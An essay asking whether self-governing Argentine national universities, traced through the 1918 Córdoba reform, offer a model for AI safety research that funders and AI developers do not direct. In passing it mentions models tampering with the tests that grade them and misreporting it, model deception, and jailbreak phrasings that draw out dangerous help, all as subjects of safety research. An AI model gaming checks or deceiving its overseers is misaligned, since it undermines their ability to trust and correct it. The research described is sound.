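# Self-governing national universities as a model for independent AI safety research

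## The two institutions being compared

AI safety research is the study of whether AI models behave as their makers intend, how they could cause serious harm, and how to prevent it. The companies that sell the models do much of this work. Most other researchers depend on those companies, a government or a donor for money, computing power or permission to examine a model. Whoever supplies these things can influence what the researchers look for and what they publish. Argentina has used a legal remedy for a similar problem for about a century. Its national universities are funded mainly with public money, but they choose their own authorities and set their own research plans, and the national constitution has guaranteed their autonomy since 1994.

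### Argentina's national universities

A national university is a public body that only Congress can create or close, by passing a law. Most of the rules for running one come from the Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley de Educación Superior* (1995), the Higher Education Law. A law that founds a university must provide for its budget and be based on a feasibility study, and the council of rectors must first report on the plan. The national state is responsible for funding. Undergraduates pay no fees, and anyone who has finished secondary school may enrol.

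The Departamento de Información Universitaria's *Síntesis de Información Estadísticas Universitarias 2016-2017*, an official count now a decade old, lists 57 national universities and four national institutes that each teach a single field. About half of all state institutions then had between 10,000 and 50,000 students, and roughly one in eight had more. The state budgeted about 4.79 trillion pesos for the national universities for 2026, according to *Universidades Nacionales Presupuesto 2026* (2026).

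Each university writes its own charter (*estatutos*), which sets up elected councils to make rules and decide policy, and a rector and deans to carry the policy out. Teachers must hold at least half the seats on a council. Students elect representatives, who must have passed at least 30 per cent of the courses in their degree. Non-teaching staff are also represented, to an extent each university decides, and a charter may give graduates seats. Argentines call this shared government *cogobierno*, or co-government. The rector serves for at least three years and must be, or have been, a professor who won a post at a national university in open competition.

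The university also appoints and dismisses its own staff. Together these powers make up institutional autonomy, the legal right of an institution to choose its authorities, rules and programme. Academic freedom is the right of an individual researcher or teacher to choose questions and publish results, even against the university's wishes. The Higher Education Law also requires universities to secure academic freedom, but institutional autonomy does not guarantee it, since a council free from ministerial control may still turn down a professor's project.

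Argentine law adds autarky, the power of an institution to administer its own funds and affairs. A university can be autarkic in this sense and still depend on the Treasury for nearly everything, although the English word suggests self-sufficiency. The constitutional clause, quoted in CINDA's *Educación Superior en Iberoamérica 2024 Informe Argentina* (2024), guarantees "autonomy and autarky". Parrino and Efron point out in *La autonomía universitaria* that the clause defines neither term.

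Argentines usually date this way of running a university from 1918, when students at Córdoba rose against a university controlled by the city's conservative Catholic families. The reform is best known for giving students a share in university government and for breaking what Pesquisa FAPESP's *One hundred years of Reform in Córdoba* describes as an autocratic and clerical model, under which many professorships were hereditary. *1918*, by the university's own museum (Museo Histórico UNC), lists autonomy, autarky, academic freedom and the periodic evaluation of professors among the principles that entered Córdoba's charter and then those of most other universities. Free tuition came in 1949. The movement reached Peru, Chile and Mexico. Its manifesto, whose opening Gonzales (2026) reprints, includes a line that also fits the later history, "The pains that remain are the freedoms that are missing."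 Argañaraz calls the violation of university autonomy a constant in Latin America.

### Developers and safety research

A developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to input. Customers pay for a subscription, or for metered access if they are firms using the model in their own software. The developer often keeps the weights to itself.

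*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) identifies at least four meanings of "AI safety": making models pursue the intended goals (alignment), testing them for dangerous abilities, engineering them for reliability, and designing institutions to govern AI. Technical safety research covers the first three.

To test a model for dangerous abilities, researchers ask it, many times and in many phrasings, to help with something like breaking into a computer network, and then judge how far the answers would get a real attacker. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes the Preparedness Team, to which OpenAI gave this job for cybersecurity, biosecurity and other fields. An alignment study might instead give the model a programming task that it can finish honestly or by tampering with the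 checks that grade it. The researchers record which it does, and whether its report mentions any tampering. Other researchers trace the model's internal activity while it answers, look for a pattern that goes with deception, for example, and alter that pattern to see whether the behaviour changes.

These studies need different degrees of model access, meaning permission to study a model, which ranges from ordinary paid use to its weights and training records. A researcher with a paid account can start on the first two, but sees the model only through any filters the company has put around it, and the company can close the account. Tracing internal activity requires either the weights or a tool that exposes that activity, run by someone who has the weights. To learn why a model cheats, rather than how often, a researcher would also want the training records and might have to train several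 versions that differ in one respect.

All of this uses compute, meaning the specialised chips and running time needed to train, run and study models. Meta has published the weights of some of its models, which gives researchers access to those models but does not establish how another company's unpublished model behaves. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says that the frontier "has outgrown any single university", and calls for a research commons with frontier-scale compute and access to state-of-the-art models, so that scientists can reach the frontier without joining one of a handful of companies.

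Developers, nonprofits, government institutes and universities all do AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five AI companies with six leading American universities and found that the companies published fewer papers on generative AI but dominated citations in safety and reliability, chiefly through work on alignment and testing. Citations measure attention, and part of the companies' lead may reflect their access to the models. A drawback of the companies' position is that, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), their voluntary commitments let them define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results, while outsiders learn what the companies choose to disclose.

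Nonprofits such as METR, a Californian group that tests AI models, rely heavily on philanthropy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems slipping out of human control, warns that these philanthropists hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk, and that institutional priorities tend to follow funding. Government institutes can be short-lived. Britain has its AI Security Institute, but Wallsten notes that the American government dismantled and repurposed its counterpart after less than two years. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, would give more weight to university researchers because it thinks nobody should take the companies' word for the safety of their products. Universities can also close institutes, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

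### The question

A law can bar ministers from choosing a university's rector, and a similar law could bar ministers, donors and chief executives from giving orders to an AI safety laboratory. If everyone obeyed that law, would the laboratory's research be free of direction?

Direction here means using power over a researcher's post, money, tools, access or publications to determine what the researcher studies or reports. An order is only one way to do this, and probably the easiest to forbid. A donor who has never given an instruction can decline to renew a grant. A developer can open a model to one study and refuse the next without giving a reason, and the researchers will plan their next study with that refusal in mind. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to recent experience in the United States, where research funding was used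 to coerce universities into ideological compliance.

The Argentine universities are in a funding dispute of their own. Balza (2026) reports in *Financiamiento universitario* that a funding law Congress ratified over a presidential veto has been on hold for a year. In November the rectors' council was asking deputies to reverse a further cut, according to Página 12's *Las universidades, contra el ajuste en el presupuesto 2027* (2026).

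That dispute also shows why the comparison is tempting. In Universidad Nacional de Río Negro's *Solicitud de intervención y puesta en conocimiento*, a letter to a United Nations rapporteur, the university's rector accuses the national government of choosing not to comply with the funding law. The national state pays for the university, but a minister cannot simply dismiss the rector for writing the letter, because the university elects its own authorities.

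Safety researchers produce unwelcome findings too. A researcher who reports, a week before a launch, that a model gives usable help with malware is asking the company to delay revenue. Under the published OpenAI framework that Caputo examined in October 2024, the company's leadership appointed the members of the group that weighed such findings, and nothing protected those members from removal.

Unlike an AI developer, a university does not depend on selling what it studies. A geologist at a national university who finds a hillside unsafe to build on costs the university nothing. A developer's researcher who finds a model unsafe may cost the employer a great deal in sales, which help pay the researcher's salary and buy the chips. Argentine law partly protects national universities from this kind of dependence. In 2015 the Congreso de la Nación Argentina barred state institutions from charging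 undergraduates and from making agreements to offer education as a profit-making service. They may sell goods and services, but the state may not cut its own contribution because of that income.

Moving safety research out of AI companies solves only part of the problem. A university or nonprofit has no model to sell, but the model it wants to study still belongs to a company that does. By contrast, most of what a national university studies does not belong to anyone with a stake in the findings.

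The two also differ in size, which may affect how much public pressure they can mobilize. Argentine universities have very large numbers of students, and mass demonstrations preceded the first of the recent funding laws. A safety laboratory with a few dozen staff could have the same legal rights but nobody to demonstrate in defense of them.

### Existing proposals

Nobody appears to have proposed the Argentine national university, or the reform of 1918, as a model for AI laboratories, so no earlier debate has tested the comparison. Argentina has a long record of how rights of self-government fare when a government dislikes the people who hold them. The existing proposals for AI have no comparable record yet.

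Caputo's proposal is the closest to this one. He would protect safety teams inside developers the way American law protects independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, can be removed only for cause, and do not depend on Congress for money. The developer's board would ratify appointments to the safety teams, members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work whether or not the company grew. Caputo concedes that this would slow decisions and that outside regulation would still be necessary. However, the researchers would not elect anyone, and the team would remain part of the company and get its authority from the board.

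Other proposals would create research institutions outside the AI developers. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has discussed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for public laboratories, "administratively and financially independent from industry", to study automated mathematics. This is close to the Argentine pairing of autonomy and autarky, though for a different subject.

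Wallsten proposes a free-standing institute of about fourteen resident scholars, with a budget of roughly $12 million a year. An irrevocable endowment would separate the funder from the research, and the scholars would set the agenda. This is a strong design, and its funding arrangement is arguably stronger than anything the Argentine universities have. But the institute would study companies, incentives and institutions, so it would need no access to proprietary models or training data.

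A laboratory that tests the models themselves cannot avoid the problem so easily. *Signals in the Noise* accepts that compute and model access from developers are "practically necessary" for its proposed monitoring body, and relies on explicit agreements to keep those contributions from influencing what the body analyses or publishes.

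## What it means to direct research, and whether freedom from it is good

An agreement that protects a laboratory from influence has to specify which kinds of influence it forbids. The kind at issue here is direction, which requires both control over something the researcher needs and an effect on the content of the work. A landlord who raises a laboratory's rent controls something it needs but ordinarily has no interest in its findings. A rival who refutes a researcher's theory at a conference may completely change the next paper but doesn't control anything the researcher needs.

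### Six channels

Research can be directed in six ways, and the crudest is control over posts. Whoever appoints the head of a laboratory can pick someone who shares their views and never need to give an order. Whoever can dismiss its researchers at will can influence everything they write. The *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, written by a committee of the American Association of University Professors, quotes a university president on the "barbarous boards" of trustees that used dismissal in this way and that in some states treated professorships as political spoils.

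An employer can also choose which problems researchers study. *The Independence of Research* (Gläser, Ash and colleagues, 2021), a review spanning several disciplines, describes a study of weapons scientists who could not choose their problems and could tell outsiders very little. The scientists felt that secure jobs, research funding and the freedom to choose their own methods made up for these restrictions.

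Allocating money and compute also directs research, but less visibly. A committee that grants all the chips requested for a study of reliability, and none for a study of deception, has chosen between them without having to criticise either.

Granting or refusing access to resources is a fourth way to direct research. The International Science Council (2020), a worldwide body of scientific organisations, lists equitable access to data, information and other resources among the requirements of free science, along with freedom of movement and expression. For AI safety researchers, the most important resource is usually the model. Refusals rarely show in the published record because the studies they prevent are never done.

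A sponsor may also hold a right to clear, delay or block publication. Some institutions refuse such terms in advance. The *Statement of Independence* of CEVR, a health research centre at Tufts Medical Center, gives the centre sole discretion over what it publishes, whatever its sponsors think. It also commits the centre to seek diverse sources of money, which is sensible because a sponsor who cannot block publication can still decline to fund later work.

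Anticipation is the hardest channel to see, because researchers learn what the people with power over them like and adjust before anyone asks. Gläser and colleagues cite evidence that some researchers in the Global South fit their topics to the expectations of foreign funders and collaborators. They also cite studies of weapons laboratories in which scientists' identities changed until their goals matched their sponsors'. Such a scientist could sincerely deny that anyone had directed their research. No law can forbid anticipation, but it depends on the other five channels, since few people change their research to please someone who has no power over them.

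### Advice, audit and competition

Gläser and colleagues define independence much more broadly, as freedom from influences that alter a researcher's choices, and they see no reason to think that more of it is always better. By that definition, a colleague who points out an error reduces the researcher's independence. Direction is narrower than influence because it excludes advice that the researcher can ignore without consequence. A suggestion from the person who approves next year's budget may therefore be direction.

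An auditor can check that the money bought the equipment on the invoice, or that the data behind a paper exist, without choosing what research gets done. The Academic Freedom Index (2026), an annual rating of countries that draws on the judgement of more than two thousand scholars, quotes a UNESCO definition of university autonomy that allows such checks. The definition requires self-government to be consistent with public accountability, especially for state money. An audit becomes direction when the auditor's measures determine which work gets done, for instance if a laboratory drops a slow experiment because it must produce a fixed number of papers to keep its funding.

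It is harder to say whether grant competitions direct research. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argued that it makes no difference whether research money is public or private, or comes from few donors or many, as long as each grant follows the judgement of other scientists about merit. Someone who loses such a competition has been judged on the quality of the proposal. But Gläser and colleagues observe that funders often set up competitions to turn researchers towards particular topics. They also raise the problem of a monopsony, a market with one buyer, which arises when there is only one funding agency. A competition is free of direction when specialists judge the proposals on merit and the losers can apply elsewhere. If the only available funder sets the theme, the competition directs research even if anyone may apply.

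### The researcher and the institution

An institution can be free of direction while the people inside it are not. At some American private colleges in 1915, a board of trustees held final legal authority and answered to no government minister. These colleges were autonomous, but a professor could still lose a post for an unwelcome opinion.

The American Association of University Professors argued that trustees appoint professors but do not employ them in the ordinary sense, much as the president appoints federal judges and cannot tell them how to rule. It made an exception for what it called proprietary institutions, such as a school that a manufacturer endows to teach the advantages of a protective tariff. It accepted such institutions as long as they did not present themselves as universities when asking the public for money. An AI company that runs a research group to defend its products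 could meet that standard by describing the group honestly.

The German constitution declares research and teaching free. The courts treat this primarily as a right of each researcher and derive the university's protection from it. But professors are civil servants, as they were in 1933, when the Nazi government began dismissing thousands of scholars in a purge of the civil service. A constitutional guarantee gave them little help once the Nazis controlled the state that employed them. Since 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court has also required that professors hold a majority of votes on university matters that affect science. Argentine law has a similar rule, which gives teachers at least half the seats on a council.

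In practice the two freedoms tend to occur together. Across 179 countries, the Academic Freedom Index finds a correlation of 0.91 between institutional autonomy and the freedom to research and teach, both averaged over 2000 to 2025. (A correlation of 1 would mean that either rating predicts the other exactly.) The Index presents this as evidence that autonomy protects individuals, and as an answer to critics who think self-governing universities silence dissenters.

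This evidence is weaker than it looks. A government that respects the courts will probably leave both universities and professors alone. The Index also counts interference by businesses, private funders and externally appointed managers as a loss of institutional autonomy, so a college with a meddling board would score badly on both measures. And a national average hides what happens in a single department. In the same data, institutional autonomy fell substantially in 43 countries between 2015 and 2025, including Argentina, where it was very well protected in 2015.

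### Power that nobody uses

On the account that the political philosopher Philip Pettit defends in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), researchers are not free if the owner of their laboratory could close it tomorrow, even if the owner has not interfered in ten years. Pettit starts from ancient Rome, where the slave of an indulgent master was still a slave. He defines interference in a choice as removing an option, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker say anything at election time, so the worker can speak freely only because the employer allows it.

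*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares such a person to a doorkeeper. Every door is open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them, and so has what Pettit calls standby control over where everyone goes.

Critics reply that this makes domination so common that it hardly matters. In examples collected by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), a strong person could overpower almost anyone, and a persuasive one could talk the gullible out of their savings. Friedman would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Shapiro imagines a bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black children, and doubts that the bully dominates the white children just as much. If a developer withdrew access only from its critics, it would be similarly unclear whether it dominated friendly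 researchers just as much.

The best answer is that a power matters when it is unchecked. A caregiver is physically able to hurt a patient, but cannot do so at will if they would go to prison for it. A check has to come from outside the person who holds the power, but it need not be legal. Pettit allows that the prospect of disgrace will sometimes be enough. The owner's good nature is not a check, because it can change without the researchers having any say.

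An owner who has never interfered still dominates the laboratory if nothing outside restrains that owner, but has not necessarily directed its research. Direction begins when researchers adjust their work to suit the owner, and it is nearly impossible to tell from outside whether they have. Ten years without a blocked paper could mean that the owner is tolerant or that the staff never submit a paper likely to annoy the owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of employees whom the boss has never threatened, but who have watched the boss fire others and do as they are told. A lawmaker can do little about the adjustment itself but can take away the power behind it, even if the owner has never used it, for example by requiring good cause for dismissal.

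### A funder's topic and a censor's veto

A funder who chooses the topic but not the result may not be directing anyone, provided the researchers can refuse the money. For Pettit, an offer that someone can refuse adds an option and removes none, so paying for research on a chosen subject is not interference. He also holds that an offer nobody can refuse reduces freedom just as a penalty would, and a laboratory with no other income is close to that position. A grant may be an offer in its first year but closer to a threat once ten salaries depend on its renewal. The funder then directs what the laboratory studies, although the researchers still decide what to report.

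A researcher whose funder fixes the topic can still find against the funder, which leaves the public much better off than a tariff school would. The danger is that important topics go unfunded. A developer could fund excellent work on how criminals misuse chatbots and none on whether its own models deceive their users, and every published finding would be true. The natural remedy is to have other funders with different interests.

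Using a security veto is a way of directing research, even when the veto is right. Suppose a researcher finds a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, and a government office forbids publishing the phrasing. The office has decided what the researcher can report. Pettit likewise treats a hindrance as a loss of freedom even when it is morally justified, which separates describing a power from judging it.

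Whether the veto is acceptable depends on how far it extends and who can overrule it. The researcher can withhold the phrasing and still announce that the model gives such help. If the veto also covers the announcement, and nobody outside the office can review it, the office can suppress an embarrassing finding by citing security. A veto held by the model's developer would be worse, because the developer may lose sales when the finding is published.

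### What sponsors do to findings

This matters mainly because what researchers report depends partly on who pays them, and the best evidence for that comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most clinical trials declare who funded them, and that trials in one area are often similar enough to compare. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) collected 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Their search ended in 2015, and the papers together covered more than 8,000 trials.

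The review reports most of its findings as risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in industry-sponsored studies as in the others. If 50 in 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in 100 industry-sponsored studies did.

| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
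| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

The reviewers graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion about them.

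The review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. The Cochrane reviewers conclude that there is an industry bias which the standard checklists miss. A company might compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, which is harder to explain innocently.

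Who handles the data may be part of the explanation. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009, along with their protocols. Academic authors entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contract research company in only one trial.

Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The comparison includes no trials without industry funding, and highly cited trials may be unusually successful.

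It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI safety. Even within medicine, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, the Cochrane evidence concerns clinical trials, and researchers know less about how industry money affects basic science. AI safety studies have no standard form like that of a drug trial, so the size of the effect in medicine can't be used to estimate its size in AI safety. The direction of the effect may also differ. A developer may want its model to look safe, while a philanthropist who gives money out of fear of AI may be more willing to believe alarming results. A clean comparison group would also be hard to find, since independent researchers often still need access from the developer.

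The review compared sources of funding, not legal forms, so it cannot show that giving a laboratory autonomy would make its findings more reliable. It does give good reason to doubt that checking a study's methods is enough.

### The case for leaving scientists alone

Polanyi objected to direction for a different reason, which was that it wastes scientists. He imagines a group of helpers who must assemble a giant jigsaw puzzle in a hurry. Dividing the pieces among them to work on separately would be useless, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. The helpers do best working in sight of one another, each watching for where a piece can go after the last one is placed. A supervisor who told them all where to put the pieces would limit the group to what one mind can work out. Polanyi thought science works the same way, with published results in place of the visible puzzle. Nobody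 knows the final picture, so the person best placed to fill each gap should decide how to do it.

Polanyi supports this with two stories. In January 1945, forty years after the theory of relativity was published, he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC programme and neither could think of a technical use for it. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein could hardly have chosen the problem for its uses. Later that year the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, began listing neglected subjects for universities to take up. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list, found it vague and trivial, and reports that the exercise had a negligible effect.

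Polanyi wanted scientists to answer to scientific opinion rather than do as they pleased. In his republic, this opinion, meaning the overlapping judgements of specialists in neighbouring fields, decides who gets posts, grants and space in journals. He admits that it sometimes suppresses original work but thinks the risk is worth taking. But peers can direct research too, and one faction can take control of a self-governing body. Gläser and colleagues cite formal modelling by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists with complete autonomy may become too cautious, so some outside constraint could help.

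Soviet history also poses a problem for Polanyi. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics for decades, but it also produced first-class mathematics, rocketry and nuclear science, and the head of the secret police personally directed the nuclear weapons programme. Polanyi credited these successes to original minds who had chosen their own problems. A better explanation may be that the regime needed a bomb that worked. A director who needs the right answer has a reason to leave the researchers' conclusions alone, even if he tightly controls the topic. A company that pays for research on the safety of its own product needs to know about dangers that could cost it money, but it has much less reason to want them published.

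### The case for priorities, accounts and oversight

Polanyi's jigsaw analogy fits some safety research better than the rest. Working out why a model deceives people is like solving a jigsaw. Running a long list of known tests on a new model before its release is closer to Polanyi's contrasting example of shelling peas, where workers can divide the job and add up the results. Someone has to make sure all the tests are finished on time. If models improve month by month, researchers who each follow the most interesting problem may neglect dull but urgent ones. Polanyi conceded that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he left the vast amount of work in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument.

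The best reply in defence of research freedom is that a funder can set the priority without choosing the approach. Nobody can tell in advance which theory or method will succeed, an argument that Gläser and colleagues associate with John Stuart Mill. An urgent problem is therefore a reason to fund several groups that disagree. Even routine testing is useful only if the testers are free to report that a model failed.

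Taxpayers have a claim too. In 1946 the heads of Britain's universities accepted that the government had a right and a duty to check that they were adequately covering every field the national interest required. The philosopher Philip Kitcher goes further and wants research priorities to be those that well-informed citizens would settle on in an ideal discussion. He proposes approximating that discussion with groups of citizen representatives. It is hard to see why researchers on public salaries should not have to explain themselves to taxpayers.

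However, a duty to explain is different from a duty to obey. Judges draw public salaries and give reasons for their rulings, but the president cannot tell them how to rule. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt also makes a democratic argument for keeping ministers at a distance, which is that voters need sources of knowledge that do not depend on those in power. A laboratory that tested AI systems the government had bought would be one such source. Citizens could reasonably choose its broad subjects and auditors could check its books, as long as neither could change its findings.

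The hardest objection to answer is that free researchers can do harm. Scientists chose to take part in the murderous experiments in Nazi concentration camps, as Gläser and colleagues point out, and the attitudes behind such experiments were older than the regime. Safety research has its own hazards, because a researcher can only find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon by trying to make it do so. Polanyi accepted that a society might stop a whole branch of science but thought it could never steer one. That view is little help to anyone who wants the research done carefully. The International Science Council includes both freedom and responsibility in a single principle.

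Defenders of independence can accept safety oversight if it is narrow. A review board can decide what precautions an experiment needs and how much detail about a dangerous method can be published, without judging whether the research question is welcome. This limit will sometimes fail, because a board can block an inconvenient project by declaring its methods unsafe. Its members should therefore have nothing to lose from what the research finds.

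## Self-government: what the 1918 reform changed

Before 1918, the councillors at Córdoba chose one another, for life. No minister picked them, so in that respect the university governed itself, but a circle of conservative Catholics ran it and the students could not remove them. This is capture, which means that people with interests of their own control an institution's decisions from inside. Autonomy does not prevent capture and can protect it, because a rule that stops outsiders from choosing the members of a university council or review board also stops them from replacing bad ones.

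### The law of 1885

Argentina's first university law, *Ley 1.597. Estatutos de las Universidades Nacionales*, fits on two pages. It required the universities of Córdoba and Buenos Aires to write their own charters within a few rules. An assembly elected the rector for four years. Each faculty had a governing council of at most fifteen members, at least a third of them professors who taught there, and each council appointed its own members. The national executive had to approve each charter. It also filled vacant chairs, choosing from a list of three candidates drawn up by the faculty council.

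Nicolás Avellaneda, the former president who proposed the law, had wanted universities to fill chairs by open competition. According to Godio's *La pretendida reforma estudiantil de 1918 y su influencia en la enseñanza*, the education minister objected and Avellaneda gave way to get the law passed. Legislators also distrusted professors as judges of their own interests, so they guaranteed them only a third of the council seats. They considered letting the executive name some councillors but decided against it, which kept the government off the councils without opening them to anyone else.

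The universities' new charters, not the law, gave councillors seats for life, as Buchbinder (2018) points out in *Reclamos corporativos y compromisos políticos*. The charters also let the remaining members name a successor when a councillor died or resigned, and they turned the law's minimum of one third professors into a maximum.

Córdoba had three faculties, so at most 45 people held all these seats, and the same people met as the assembly that elected the rector. Many were prominent lawyers, doctors or politicians. Most did not teach, though they made the rules on exams and attendance. According to Buchbinder's *La reforma universitaria entre pasado y presente*, they often gave political connections more weight than merit when they drew up lists of candidates for chairs.

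Buenos Aires had the same system until 1906. After student protests closed the law faculty for about a year, the university got round the law without changing it, in what the historian Halperín Donghi, quoted by Godio, called a "small masterpiece of legal subtlety". It kept the old councils as academies that only gave advice, and handed the government of the faculties to new councils, whose members the professors proposed for fixed terms.

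Members of the university in Córdoba proposed similar changes in 1907, 1914 and 1916, but failed each time. A degree was the way into the city's ruling class, and Buchbinder thinks this helps explain why the people who controlled the degrees resisted so hard. Antonio Nores, a delegate from the medical faculty, wrote the 1914 proposal, though students would later treat him as a symbol of the old regime.

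### Córdoba in 1918

The protest started in September 1917, when the director of the university hospital set a curfew for the student trainees who lived there and they went on strike. *La reforma universitaria cordobesa en 1918* (Agüero, 2022) reports that the university abolished the residence in December, which left about 36 trainees without room and board. Engineering students, and then the rest of the student body, joined the protest over new attendance and exam rules that were hard on students with jobs. *Cronología de la reforma universitaria* (González and Vera de Flachs, 2018) records that the university's governing council resolved on 20 March 1918 not to consider any student petition. The students called a general strike on 31 March, and the university closed two days later.

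Their petition of 1 April to the education minister covered much more than the hospital. It asked for elected faculty councils, competitions for chairs and freedom for people outside the official teaching staff to offer courses. The only vote it requested for students and graduates was in the assembly that chose the rector. The students accepted that any change had to fit the law of 1885 for the moment, and hoped Congress would amend it.

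By then the university was considering a reform of its own. In December its council had begun to study the 1916 proposal to copy the Buenos Aires system, and in March it tried to speed up the work. The council had let three proposals fail in ten years, but it took this one up within months of the first strike. Agüero sees the council's effort as a late reaction to the threat of an intervention, in which the national government replaces a university's authorities with its own official. The rector even sent the government a memorandum asking for an outsider to take over and apply the Buenos Aires charter.

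President Hipólito Yrigoyen, elected in 1916 under a new law that made voting secret and compulsory for men, received the students on 11 April and that day appointed José Nicolás Matienzo, the attorney general, to take charge of the university. By 7 May the president had approved a charter under which full and substitute professors elected the councils. Matienzo then dismissed the rector, the deans and every councillor with more than two years' service. Reformers won the council elections of 28 May easily, helped by the resignation of several conservative Catholic teachers.

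On 15 June, 42 of the 45 councillors met to elect a rector. The students wanted Enrique Martínez Paz, the young law professor behind the 1916 proposal. On the first ballot, Nores, who chaired the board of the city's Catholic newspaper, got 15 votes, Martínez Paz 12, and a third candidate, Centeno, 10. The second ballot went 15, 13 and 9. While the deans were counting the third, word spread that most of Centeno's votes were going to Nores. Students broke up the meeting with shouts and firecrackers, smashed doors, and declared a strike before anyone could announce a result. Buchbinder records that Nores had won.

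The students concluded that professors could not be trusted to reform the university. Their manifesto of 21 June, reprinted as *Manifiesto liminar de la reforma universitaria* (2025), calls Matienzo's reform sincerely liberal but complains that it had left a caste of professors in charge. The complaint is fair, because the professors who voted in May owed their chairs to lists drawn up by the old councils. But Nores led both ballots that were fully counted, under rules much like those the students had asked for, and the students would not accept defeat.

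In August President Yrigoyen named a new official to take over, and Nores resigned in protest. Conservatives rejected the official too, so Yrigoyen turned to his education minister, José Salinas. Salinas had still not arrived on 9 September, when 83 students seized the university building. Reformers blamed a provincial minister for jailing the students. Yrigoyen sent Salinas to Córdoba three days after the seizure.

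The charter that Salinas issued in October closely followed one that Yrigoyen had just approved for Buenos Aires. Vidal's *La Reforma Universitaria de 1918 y la Unión Cívica Radical* gives the main clauses of Salinas's charter. An assembly of all the full professors, an equal number of substitutes and an equal number of students proposed the members of each faculty council. The council then formally appointed them, which satisfied the law of 1885. This was the beginning of co-government, although the students gained votes rather than seats. The *Decreto aprobatorio de los estatutos de la Universidad de Buenos Aires* (Poder Ejecutivo de la Nación, 1918) required any councillor who was not a professor to hold a degree.

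### Reform by decree

The national government imposed on the university the self-government that students had asked for. Salinas named the new rector, the councillors and the professors by decree. He held no competitions for chairs, although Vidal considers these the students' main demand. The student vote, which made the reform famous, had never been a leading demand in Córdoba. Vidal thinks many of the more radical ideas came from students in Buenos Aires.

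The law of 1885 stayed in force until 1947, so the executive still had the power to approve charters and appoint professors. This makes 1918 an awkward precedent for autonomy. Capture ended at Córdoba because the university was not fully autonomous and the students could appeal to a president who happened to be on their side. A council that no government could overrule or remove might have outlasted the strike. Later governments also used interventions against elected councils.

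The president may also have received political support in exchange for his help. Newspapers reported that leaders of the student federation had promised to back his Radical Party in November's election for governor of the province. The federation's president, Enrique Barros, denied it, but Vidal thinks his explanation more or less confirmed the story. When the leaders sent Yrigoyen a gushing telegram, more than two hundred students signed a cooler one. Carlos Suárez Pinto, who resigned from the federation, accused it of "servile silence" about the missing competitions, though he belonged to a rival party and was not a neutral witness.

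### Was the reform a myth?

Historians disagree about how much of this was new. The first accounts, some by participants, treated 1918 as part of the democratic change that had brought Yrigoyen to power. In this version, the old elite lost the presidency, retreated to institutions like the University of Córdoba, and then lost control of those as well. Writers in the 1960s, when student movements were active in France, Mexico and the United States, put more weight on the students' political commitments. Buchbinder thinks historians have overrated politics and neglected many everyday grievances about exams, fees and bad teaching. Students in Buenos Aires were already demanding a "university reform" in 1871, after a law student who had failed an exam killed himself.

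The boldest critic, Finocchiaro (2014), calls the reform a myth in *El mito reformista*. In the passages that Godio quotes and summarises, Finocchiaro argues that the law of 1885 had already given the universities considerable autonomy for its time. Buenos Aires had got rid of its life councillors in 1906, and Córdoba's students began by asking for much the same. On this view, the demands in Buenos Aires had been at least as large as Córdoba's, and the 1918 movement spread because national politics had opened up since then. Graciano argues instead that a rebellion against the professors' authority led to a deep academic transformation. Bacolla and Mauro's *La Reforma Universitaria* describes a survey that Córdoba's student federation launched in 1920 to establish the results of the reform, and even then the answers differed.

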